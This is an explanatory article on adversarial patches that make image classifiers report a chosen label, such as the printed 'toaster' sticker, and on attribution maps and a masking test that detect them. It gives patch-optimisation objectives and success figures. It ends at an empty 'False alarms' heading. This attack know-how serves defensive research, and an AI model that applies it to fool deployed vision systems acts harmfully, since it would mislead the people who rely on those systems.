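# Adversarial patches and attribution maps: how a small sticker captures an image classifier and its explanation

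## Image classifiers, adversarial inputs and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". An adversarial patch is a small image region that an attacker optimises to alter the classifier's output, changing its pixels by any amount. Someone who prints such a patch and lays it beside a banana can make the classifier label the picture "toaster". Attribution methods give each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to a class score, and a saliency map, or heatmap, shows those numbers as an image. Heatmaps usually highlight an adversarial patch, so defenders have used them to find patches. Attackers have responded with patches and perturbations that leave the heatmap looking normal or scramble it.

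### From pixels to a label

Most research on patches uses convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. The sums for each filter form a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. The network then sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and often shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps in the same way. After five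 such layers, the network has 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, and the last layers combine these 9,216 values into one number per class.

Zeiler and Fergus also looked at which patterns activated the feature maps in each layer. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. However, one fifth-layer map responded to grass in the background rather than the labelled object.

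A value in a feature map depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) gives an example in which a first-layer value with a 5×5 filter depends on a 5×5 block of pixels in all three colours. A second layer of 5×5 filters, moving one pixel at a time, widens the block to 9×9, and further layers widen it again. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that the influence of pixels within the receptive field roughly follows a bell curve, so the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of it.

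The number that the network computes for each class is the class score, or logit, and it can take any value. Softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into positive confidences that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose banana scores 5, toaster 3 and baseball 1, and there are no other classes. Banana gets a confidence of about 87% and toaster 12%. Raising the toaster score to 8 gives toaster 95% and drops banana below 5%, although the banana score has not changed. An attacker therefore does not need to erase the banana. A probability can also rise merely because other classes' scores fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with scores instead of probabilities in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

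Simonyan and colleagues also drew the first saliency map of this kind. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels lists, for each pixel value, how fast the score would rise if that value alone increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is used in training to adjust a network's weights, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Here the weights stay fixed and only the picture varies. Near the given picture $I$, the score is approximately a weighted sum, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient. For each pixel, they plotted the largest absolute entry among its three colours. Bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most, so the map is useful both for explaining a label and for attacking it.

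### Faint perturbations and visible patches

The best-known attack of the faint kind comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their fast gradient sign method adds to the picture $x$ the perturbation

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A change too small to see altered the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. In a separate test, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer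 Vision* (2018) puts the ImageNet error rate under this attack at about 63–69% for $\epsilon$ between 2 and 32, so making the change 16 times larger adds little to the error rate.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out the usual argument for why such small changes matter, which starts from a linear score $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\eta$ adds $w \cdot \eta$ to the score, and choosing $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes the change to every pixel raise it. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If every weight had size 0.001 and every value moved by 8/255 (about 0.03), these changes would add 4.7 to the score. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.01.

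Deep networks are not linear, however. A ReLU network is linear only within pieces, so the argument holds only if the original and altered pictures lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along random ones. The linear sum still shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why the attack works on deep networks.

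A patch attack changes a limited area of a picture but can alter the pixels there by any amount. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used both patches and faint perturbations. Their patches covered 64×64 pixels of a 224×224 picture, about 8.2% of the area, and could take any colours. Their perturbations could alter every pixel, but only up to a small limit, such as 8/255 of the brightness range. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, contrast diffuse digital changes with patches and stickers that an attacker can physically add to a scene. Brown and colleagues' *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced printable, universal patches, including the toaster patch.

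The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights and compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can at most submit pictures and see the outputs. *PatchCleanser* (2021) lists Brown and colleagues' patch as white-box, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that it works in both settings. Both can be right, because an attacker can optimise a patch on networks whose gradients are available and then use it on another. *PatchCleanser* also describes a black-box attack that finds its patches without gradients, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

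### Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient can miss the pixels that produced a classification. A class score may climb steeply as evidence for the class appears and then level off, at which point the gradient is zero even for the pixels that raised the score. To address this, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution.

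Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, and moves in a straight line to the actual picture $x$, adding up gradients on the way. For pixel value $i$ and network output $F$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the picture that brighten from black to the original as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

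Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. They use a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

- The plain gradient at 2 is 0, because the function is flat there.
- The path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 while $2\alpha$ is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2.
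- Multiplying by the distance, 2 − 0, gives an attribution of 1.

The function also changes by $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. In general, the attributions over all pixel values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness can be used to check the computation, which in practice replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. In the example, five equal steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

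Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero against a black baseline, even if its blackness is part of the pattern that the network recognises. A baseline of random noise would not force that attribution to zero. The attributions also depend on the path. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which features can switch on, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, so a heatmap means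 little unless its author states them.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, explains a score in terms of feature maps. It normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the maps respond to object parts and still keep their positions. Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before softmax, $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. The method first gives each map a weight, the average gradient of the score over that map, and then adds the weighted maps together:

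$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

If a feature map responds to chrome edges and increasing its activation would raise the toaster score, its weight is positive and the heatmap brightens wherever the feature map is active. The ReLU discards positions where the weighted sum is negative, since these probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the heatmap sometimes spread to objects of other classes.

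The heatmap is coarse. On VGG, a widely used ImageNet network, it has 14×14 cells, each standing for 16×16 pixels of a 224×224 picture, so a 64×64 patch takes up about 16 of the 196 cells. Pixels outside a cell also affect its brightness, because its receptive field is wider than the cell. Laying the heatmap over the picture therefore makes sense only to the extent that influence is concentrated near the centre of that field.

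Each Grad-CAM map is computed for one class, and it is easy to look at the map for the wrong class. Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a confidence above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a confidence of about $10^{-20}$. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, and the researchers took this as a sign of robustness. But the network no longer predicted those labels, so the map relevant to the error is the one for "airliner".

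### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map is made without calculus, by covering parts of a picture and measuring how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a picture with a grey square, ran the classifier again and recorded its confidence in the correct class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the square moves by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, and that the changes at all its positions form the heatmap. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply reduced the confidence in "pomeranian" and changed the label to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so strong activity inside a network is a poor guide to what affects the label.

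The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works with black-box access. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes this as an advantage over gradient methods. However, it takes more computation. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 16 across one 224×224 picture requires 169 runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The grey square may also lower a score simply because the network never saw such pictures in training, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raise about tests that alter pixels in general.

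### Faithfulness and stability

An attribution map is faithful if it identifies the true cause of the classifier's output. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by using occlusion maps as the reference. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with them was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, but still weak for two maps meant to explain the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. When maps of an ordinary photograph disagree, the true cause is unknown, so a strange map could result from either the network's behavior or a poor method. With a patch, the cause is partly known. Subramanya and colleagues argue that if the attacker changed only the pixels inside the patch and the label changed, the cause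 of the new label must lie inside the patch.

An attribution map is stable if it stays the same when the input barely changes. Jha and colleagues point to attacks that break stability without changing the label, by producing near-identical pictures with different attributions. A map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but unfaithful. An unstable map isn't necessarily wrong either. Subramanya and colleagues note that a perturbation spread over the whole picture can strengthen the evidence for the same label in a new place, in which case a faithful map should change.

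## How a universal patch makes a classifier report a chosen label

An attacker usually optimises a faint perturbation for a single picture, and it works only on that picture. The method in *Adversarial Patch* instead replaces part of the picture and optimises the replacement on many pictures at once. An attacker can therefore make a patch without knowing the scene and share the file for others to print.

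### Optimising the patch

The method needs an operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$, that pastes a patch $p$ into a picture $x$. It applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch and then writes the result over the picture at location $l$. A mask marks which pixels belong to the patch, so the patch can have any shape. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the pasting step as

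$$x \oplus p = (1 - \mu) \odot x + \mu \odot p$$

where the mask $\mu$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The formula contains only multiplication and addition, so backpropagation can carry a gradient from the class score back to the patch's own pixels.

Brown and colleagues then look for the patch with the highest average log-probability of the target class, which can be written as

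$$V(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\; \log P_{\text{target}}\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{target}}$ is the network's confidence in the target class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training pictures, locations and transformations from a chosen range $T$. Each optimisation step pastes the current patch into randomly chosen pictures at random places, sizes and angles. It then computes the gradient of the target class's log-probability with respect to the patch's pixels, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability. The network's weights stay fixed.

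Averaging over many pictures during optimisation makes the patch universal. A pattern optimised on a single photograph can depend on what lies next to it, such as an edge that continues into the patch. That dependence doesn't help on other photographs, so over many steps only the changes that help on most backgrounds accumulate.

Averaging over locations also removes the patch's dependence on position. A network applies the same filters everywhere, but it often moves them in steps of two or more pixels and shrinks its feature maps in fixed blocks, so shifting a pattern by one pixel can change the values that reach later layers.

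Averaging over transformations helps the patch work when it is photographed tilted or from further away, but only within the range $T$. According to Pintor and colleagues, the original set-up used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, and the printable toaster sticker in *Adversarial Patch* comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

Because the objective uses the logarithm of the target's probability, raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the objective, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1. The optimisation therefore favours changes that help on the pictures and placements where the patch still fails.

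### The toaster experiments

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four things to paste into a picture:

- a patch optimised on all five networks together, with its success averaged over the five (the white-box ensemble attack)
- a patch optimised and tested on a single network
- a patch optimised on four networks and tested on the fifth, whose gradients the attack never used (the black-box attack)
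- a photograph of a real toaster, as a control.

The experiment for each patch size used 400 randomly chosen test pictures, with the patch pasted at a random location in each. That sample size gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, which is small enough to distinguish strong patches from weak ones.

The optimised patches were far better than the toaster photograph at making the classifier report the target class, so a patch does more than add a small picture of that class to the scene. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the patch being more salient to the network than real objects are, but later researchers dispute that claim.

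*Adversarial Patch* reports its success rates only as curves. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, read them as showing that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions. On a 224×224 picture, that is a square with sides of about 71 pixels. *Adversarial Patch* also cites an attack that fools a classifier on most 32×32 pictures by changing one pixel, about 0.1% of the area. But that attack succeeds with any wrong label and chooses its pixel separately for each picture, while the universal patch has to produce one particular label out of 1,000, at random locations on pictures not used to train it.

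A patch can also be made to look harmless. The general method keeps every pixel value of the patch within a set distance of a starting image. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues instead minimised the distance between the patch and a tie-dye pattern, and gave the patch the outline of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effect but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues put the area needed for similar success at about 35% of the picture.

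In the best-known demonstration, the researchers photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then laid a patch, printed on a standard colour printer, on the table and took another photograph. The banana was still in view, but VGG16 labelled this photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The demonstration shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but not that it works on an unfamiliar classifier, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to optimise the patch. Brown and colleagues tested that on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition phone app. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well, which may partly explain the weak effect.

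Camera position also limits how well a patch works. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each scene and rendered it from many viewpoints. In seven scenes, the patch success rates it predicted agreed with those from photographs of physical patches 99.3% of the time by the paper's measure, compared with 93.5% for the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the image. The shortcut was least accurate at close range and slanting angles, where it could predict a high success rate for a physical patch that almost never worked.

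In tests on larger sets of scenes, a patch that succeeded from the view it was made for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. Patches optimised with more realistic changes of geometry worked over a wider range. Rotating and resizing a flat patch, as in the toaster experiments, leaves out the distortion that comes from viewing it at a slant. The sticker did work on the tabletop, but one successful photograph is weak evidence of how it performs as a camera moves around it.

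### LaVAN: small patches away from the object

In "LaVAN: Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise", Karmon and colleagues studied how small a visible patch could be if it did not have to work when printed. They attacked Inception-v3 with 42×42-pixel patches in 299×299-pixel images, about 2% of the area, and placed them near the corners so that they would usually not cover the main object.

Their objective uses the class scores $M$ from before softmax:

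$$\arg\max_\delta \left[ M(y_{\text{target}} \mid x') - M(y_{\text{source}} \mid x') \right], \qquad x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise, $m$ is the mask and $y_{\text{source}}$ is the label the network gave the clean picture. Each step raises the target's score and lowers the source's. In the written algorithm, the second term uses the class with the highest score at that moment, so if a third class takes the lead, the next steps lower its score too.

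The gradient of the toaster objective, $\log P_{\text{target}}$, is $1 - P_{\text{target}}$ with respect to the target's score and $-P_j$ with respect to the score of any other class $j$. When the network is almost certain of "banana", these values are close to +1 for the target and −1 for banana, much as in LaVAN's formula. As the target's probability approaches 1, both gradients shrink towards zero, whereas those in LaVAN's formula stay the same size. Karmon and colleagues report that using separate scores made the optimisation converge faster.

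They first made noise for one picture, one target class and one location at a time, using up to 10,000 steps for each. They let the noise take values outside the normal brightness range, which no printed patch or ordinary image file can contain. They compare this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. The target class reached 90% confidence in 79% of the attempts, though another passage of the paper gives 75 out of 100.

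When the researchers moved this noise by a single pixel, the network went back to the original label with high confidence. The noise also failed in other pictures, unless they copied a border of the original picture along with it. The optimisation had evidently relied on how the noise lined up with its surroundings. Averaging over pictures and locations prevents this.

To make each universal patch, Karmon and colleagues chose a random picture from a set of 100 and a random location at every step. They stopped when the target class had reached 90% confidence 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted each one into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures. The table compares the results with those for single pictures.

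| Patch and test | Target has at least 90% confidence | Target is the top label | Original label is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, one location, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, new pictures, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, new pictures, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The patch in the last row is the closest to one that someone could use in practice. Its attack success rate of 74% is high for a patch covering 2% of the area, but the test used the same network that the attack had optimised against and did not rotate or resize the patches.

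The researchers also moved the patches that had unrestricted values across each test picture, two pixels at a time. On average, the classifier gave the target label at least 90% confidence at 83% of the locations. This was nearly twice the rate in the bottom right corner, which may be a difficult place for a patch to work.

Success also varied by class. On pictures of bananas, patches with valid pixel values produced an average confidence of 0.98 in the target class when it was "baseball" and 0.06 when it was "volcano". On pictures of academic gowns, the average was 0.18 for "baseball" and zero for almost every other target. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square suits classes with a distinctive local structure, such as baseballs, better than classes recognised by their overall shape, though they tested too few classes to be sure.

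In these experiments, "banana" is sometimes the correct label and sometimes the attack's target. In the tabletop demonstration, the object on the table is a banana, and the sticker makes the classifier report "toaster". "Banana" is also the correct label that the attack has to displace in Karmon and colleagues' comparison by class. Jha and colleagues, who later tested a way of detecting patches, used banana and toaster patches made with the method from *Adversarial Patch* and a baseball patch made with LaVAN. They named each patch after its target class, so a banana patch should make a classifier report "banana" for a picture of something else.

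### Patch size and placement

Optimising a universal patch takes a lot of computation, so Pintor and colleagues published ten finished ones for testing classifiers. Each is 50×50 pixels, about 5% of a 224×224 picture, and has its own target class, such as "banana", "plate" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches on three older networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), using only 20 training pictures for each patch. During optimisation, they randomly rotated and shifted the patches but kept their size fixed.

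They then pasted the ten patches into 5,000 test pictures. The attack success rate was between 26% and 61% on the three networks used for the optimisation, and between 2% and 11% on three standard networks not used for it. It was below 1% on three networks with adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked pictures so that it learns to resist such attacks.

A patch can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when it rarely produces the target label. GoogLeNet classified 70% of the clean pictures correctly but only 47% of the patched ones. It reported the target class for just 9% of the patched pictures, but the target was among its five highest-scoring classes for 33%. The patch had raised the target's score on many pictures, but not enough to rank it first. The adversarially trained networks also lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, almost entirely to labels other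 than the target.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, used the same patches to study placement. Their dataset, PatchMap, records a ResNet-50's output with a patch at each point of a grid spaced two pixels apart. They tested the patches at full size (50×50 pixels) and shrunk to 25×25 and 10×10. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct label to any wrong one, so their success rates are not comparable with those above.

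When placed at random, the plate patch changed 39% of ResNet-50's correct labels at 50×50 pixels and 19% at 25×25. Size mattered much less when the attacker could try every location and keep the best one for each picture. At least one location worked for 84% of pictures at 50×50, 79% at 25×25 and 69% at 10×10, where the patch covers 0.2% of the picture. Even a weak patch has many chances to succeed across thousands of locations, so the best-location figures show the worst case for the classifier rather than a sticker's typical effect.

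An attacker may not be able to try every location, so Kimhi and colleagues tested a way to choose one without access to the classifier. They used a separate segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to objects, then placed the patch where it covered the most of those pixels. With the full-size plate patch, this changed 46% of ResNet-50's correct labels, compared with 39% for random placement. The gain over random placement was 6 to 7 percentage points across four standard networks, and 3 points, from 36% to 39%, on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

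Part of this gain probably comes from hiding the object. The occlusion experiment with the Pomeranian showed that a plain grey square over a dog's face can also change the label. A count of all wrong labels cannot separate that effect from the patch's own effect of making the classifier favour the target class. LaVAN's corner patches are better evidence of the second effect, because they usually left the object uncovered and still produced the chosen label.

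PatchMap's coverage is also less certain than its description as "spatially exhaustive" suggests. Testing every combination of picture, patch, size and grid point would require about 19 billion runs of the network, but Kimhi and colleagues report about 110 million, or 0.6% of that. Excluding locations where the patch would extend past the edge of the picture cannot explain the gap.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim that placement has a much larger effect. They trained a second network to produce patches and used a Grad-CAM map to decide where to put them. On ResNet-50, a 32×32 patch placed this way succeeded for 98% of pictures, compared with 5% for a patch in the centre. On ViT-B/32, the centre worked better, with 98% success compared with 33% for Grad-CAM placement. This reversal makes it hard to draw a general rule from their results.

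### Newer architectures

Most of these networks are convolutional. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square tiles, often 16×16 pixels each, and repeatedly update each tile's values using a weighted mix of the other tiles' values. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the ten ImageNet-Patch patches on both kinds in *The Unseen Adversaries*. Half of their results appear below. ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny are transformers, and only ResNet-18 was used in the original optimisation.

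| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with patch | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The patches barely affected the transformers. When Kumar and Agarwal also added Gaussian noise, a fine random grain like that in a photograph taken in poor light, the attack success rate rose on every network (last column), possibly because the grain weakens the evidence for the real object more than it weakens the patch. Tests on clean photographs may therefore understate how well a patch works in ordinary conditions.

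These patches came from three old convolutional networks, so their low figures on transformers do not show that transformers resist patches in general. An attacker with access to a transformer can optimise against it directly. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that transformers coped better than convolutional networks when ordinary corruption such as noise affected some of the tiles, but worse when an attacker optimised the changes. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that the adversarial region in this attack had to line up exactly with the tiles, and that a shift of one pixel could sharply reduce the attack's success. A sticker in front of a camera will rarely line up that well, so the attacker would need to average over locations during the optimisation.

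Patches made for convolutional networks can also transfer far better than the table suggests. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports success rates from 40% to over 99% on different transformers, depending on their pre-training. But that study used only pictures of people and counted any failure to report "person" as a success, which is much easier than producing a chosen label.

The older methods do make transformers report a chosen label when the attacker has white-box access. In *IAP*, a study of nearly invisible patches, Dutta and Zhang (2025) reran the methods of Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues for comparison, with "toaster" as the target class. Both methods succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures on two Swin Transformers, about as often as on ResNet-50 and VGG16. The patches covered 14% of the picture, and the set-up suggests that Dutta and Zhang optimised a new one for each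 picture. Their results therefore don't show that a single printed toaster sticker would work on transformers as it did on VGG16.

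## Masking the pixels with the highest attribution: banana, toaster and baseball patches

If a patch supplies most of the evidence for a false label, removing a small part of the patch might change the label. The evidence for a real object usually spreads over more of the picture, so its label should stay the same after a similar loss. Jha and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It blacks out the pixels with the highest attribution and checks whether the label changes. This masking test needs no training data and no knowledge of how the attack works.

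### The causal neighbourhood

Take a picture $x$ with $k$ pixels, and rank the pixels by their Integrated Gradients attribution for the label that the classifier reported. Masking a pixel means giving it the value it has in the baseline picture, which is black. For a fraction $\delta$, the causal neighbourhood of $x$ contains every picture that results from masking some or all of the top $\delta k$ pixels:

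$$N_\delta(x) = \{\, G(x, M) : M \subseteq \text{the top } \lceil \delta k \rceil \text{ pixels} \,\}$$

Here $G(x, M)$ is the picture with the pixels in the set $M$ blacked out. If the classifier gives every picture in this neighbourhood the same label, $x$ is $\delta$-robust.

Nobody can check a whole neighbourhood. Ten pixels already give 1,024 pictures, and 358 pixels give more than $10^{107}$. The algorithm therefore tries only one picture for each fraction, the one with all of the top pixels blacked out:

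1. Compute the Integrated Gradients attributions for the reported label.
2. Keep the pixels with positive attributions and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Black out a small top fraction of these and run the classifier again.
4. If the label is the same, increase the fraction by a fixed step and repeat.
5. When the label changes, or no pixels remain, return the fraction reached.

A picture is suspicious if its label changes when only a small fraction of its pixels is masked. For a whole dataset, Jha and colleagues plot the share of pictures whose label has changed by each fraction. They call this share the attribution sensitivity, although their formula gives the share whose label has not changed.

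Checking one picture instead of all of them relies on the theorem that, if masking some of the top pixels changes the label, masking all of those pixels changes it too. Jha and colleagues derive this from monotonicity, the assumption that including a pixel with a positive attribution always favours the reported label. They also require the masked pixels to have positive attributions throughout the neighbourhood, which is impossible if taken literally, because a blacked-out pixel has zero attribution.

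Even in a looser sense, a deep network need not be monotonic. An attribution summarises a pixel's effect while all the pixels brighten together, so it does not determine the pixel's effect once its neighbours are removed. A pixel that completes an edge may support one class when the rest of the edge is present and another when the rest is missing.

The label also depends on how the other classes score. Suppose toaster scores 8 and banana 5. Masking one group of pixels lowers the toaster score to 4, so the label becomes "banana". Masking a second group lowers toaster by another 0.5 and banana by 2, leaving toaster at 3.5 and banana at 3. The label is "toaster" again, although every masked pixel had supported the toaster score. An algorithm that tested the larger mask without first testing the smaller one would miss the change to "banana".

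The detection results are counts of observed label changes, so they do not depend on the theorem. But without the theorem, a picture that passes the test may still have nearby masked versions with a different label.

### Results on patched pictures

Jha and colleagues tested three patches on the Inception-v3 classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures: a banana patch and a toaster patch, both with a "patch size of 25%", and a 50×50-pixel baseball patch made with LaVAN. The banana patch produced its target label on 347 pictures, the toaster patch on 376 and the baseball patch on 747. The masking results include only these successful attacks, and the table compares them with clean pictures and faintly perturbed ones.

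| Pictures | Label changed after masking the top 0.4% |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| Banana patch | 99.71% |
| Toaster patch | 98.14% |
| Baseball patch | 99.20% |
| Fast gradient sign method, three strengths | 71–76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97% |

For the patches, these percentages correspond to 346 of 347 pictures, 369 of 376 and 741 of 747, so the test missed 14 of the 1,470 successful attacks. The percentages measure how often the test detected an attack, not how often it restored the correct label, because a picture whose label changes from "banana" to another wrong label still counts.

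One example is a photograph of a yawl, a two-masted sailing boat. The top 2% of attributions included the people on board in the clean photograph, but not after the researchers added a banana patch. The researchers masked the pixels with the top 0.2% and the top 4% of attributions in each version. The clean photograph kept its label and the patched one lost it, and most of the masked pixels in the patched version lay on or around the patch. An example with the baseball patch, masked at 0.2% and 2%, gave the same result.

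### Digits and faint perturbations

The researchers also ran the test on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Masking the top 10% of attributions changed the label on 6% of clean digits, and masking the top 20% changed it on 19%. Masking the top 20% changed the label on 72% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method and 68% of those altered by PGD, which takes many smaller steps of the same kind. The rate was 67% for DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that switches the label, and 53% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also keeps the change small.

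In one example, a perturbation made the network classify a 9 as a 4. The top of the digit then had a negative attribution, presumably because a closed loop is evidence against a 4. The masking test ignores negative attributions, so it does not use this clue.

The comparison between clean and attacked digits may not be quite fair. The strokes of a digit fill only about a fifth of the image's 784 pixels, and the black background has zero attribution. Masking 20% of all the pixels would erase most clean digits, yet 81% of them kept their label, so the percentage must refer to pixels with positive attributions, as in the algorithm. A perturbation that turns parts of the background grey can give more pixels positive attributions. In that case, masking 20% of them removes more pixels from an attacked digit than from a clean one.

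On ImageNet, masking undid the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks almost as often as it undid the patches, although neither attack confines its changes to a small region. Both change the image only slightly, so it tends to end up just across the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance might push it back.

Raj (2020), who also co-wrote the masking study, gives some direct evidence in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* that DeepFool attacks are generally fragile. Raj attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures with DeepFool and then classified randomly altered copies of each one. This recovered the correct label for 93.4% of the pictures on CaffeNet and 96.55% on GoogLeNet, without any attributions. Both networks are older than Inception-v3, and the random changes were not black pixels. Still, the 95% for DeepFool in the masking test could easily come from this general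 fragility.

This explanation is less convincing for patches. Their optimisation keeps raising the target class's probability long after the label has changed, which should leave the patched image further from the decision boundary. When Kumar and Agarwal added random noise to images with ImageNet-Patch patches, the attack success rate rose. They used different patches and networks, but the attacks did not behave as if any disturbance would undo them.

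*ML-LOO*, another detector for faint perturbations, also relies on attributions but does not use the masking procedure. Its developers found that attributions differ significantly between attacked and original pictures. The detector flags a picture when a measure of the spread of its attribution scores crosses a threshold.

### False alarms

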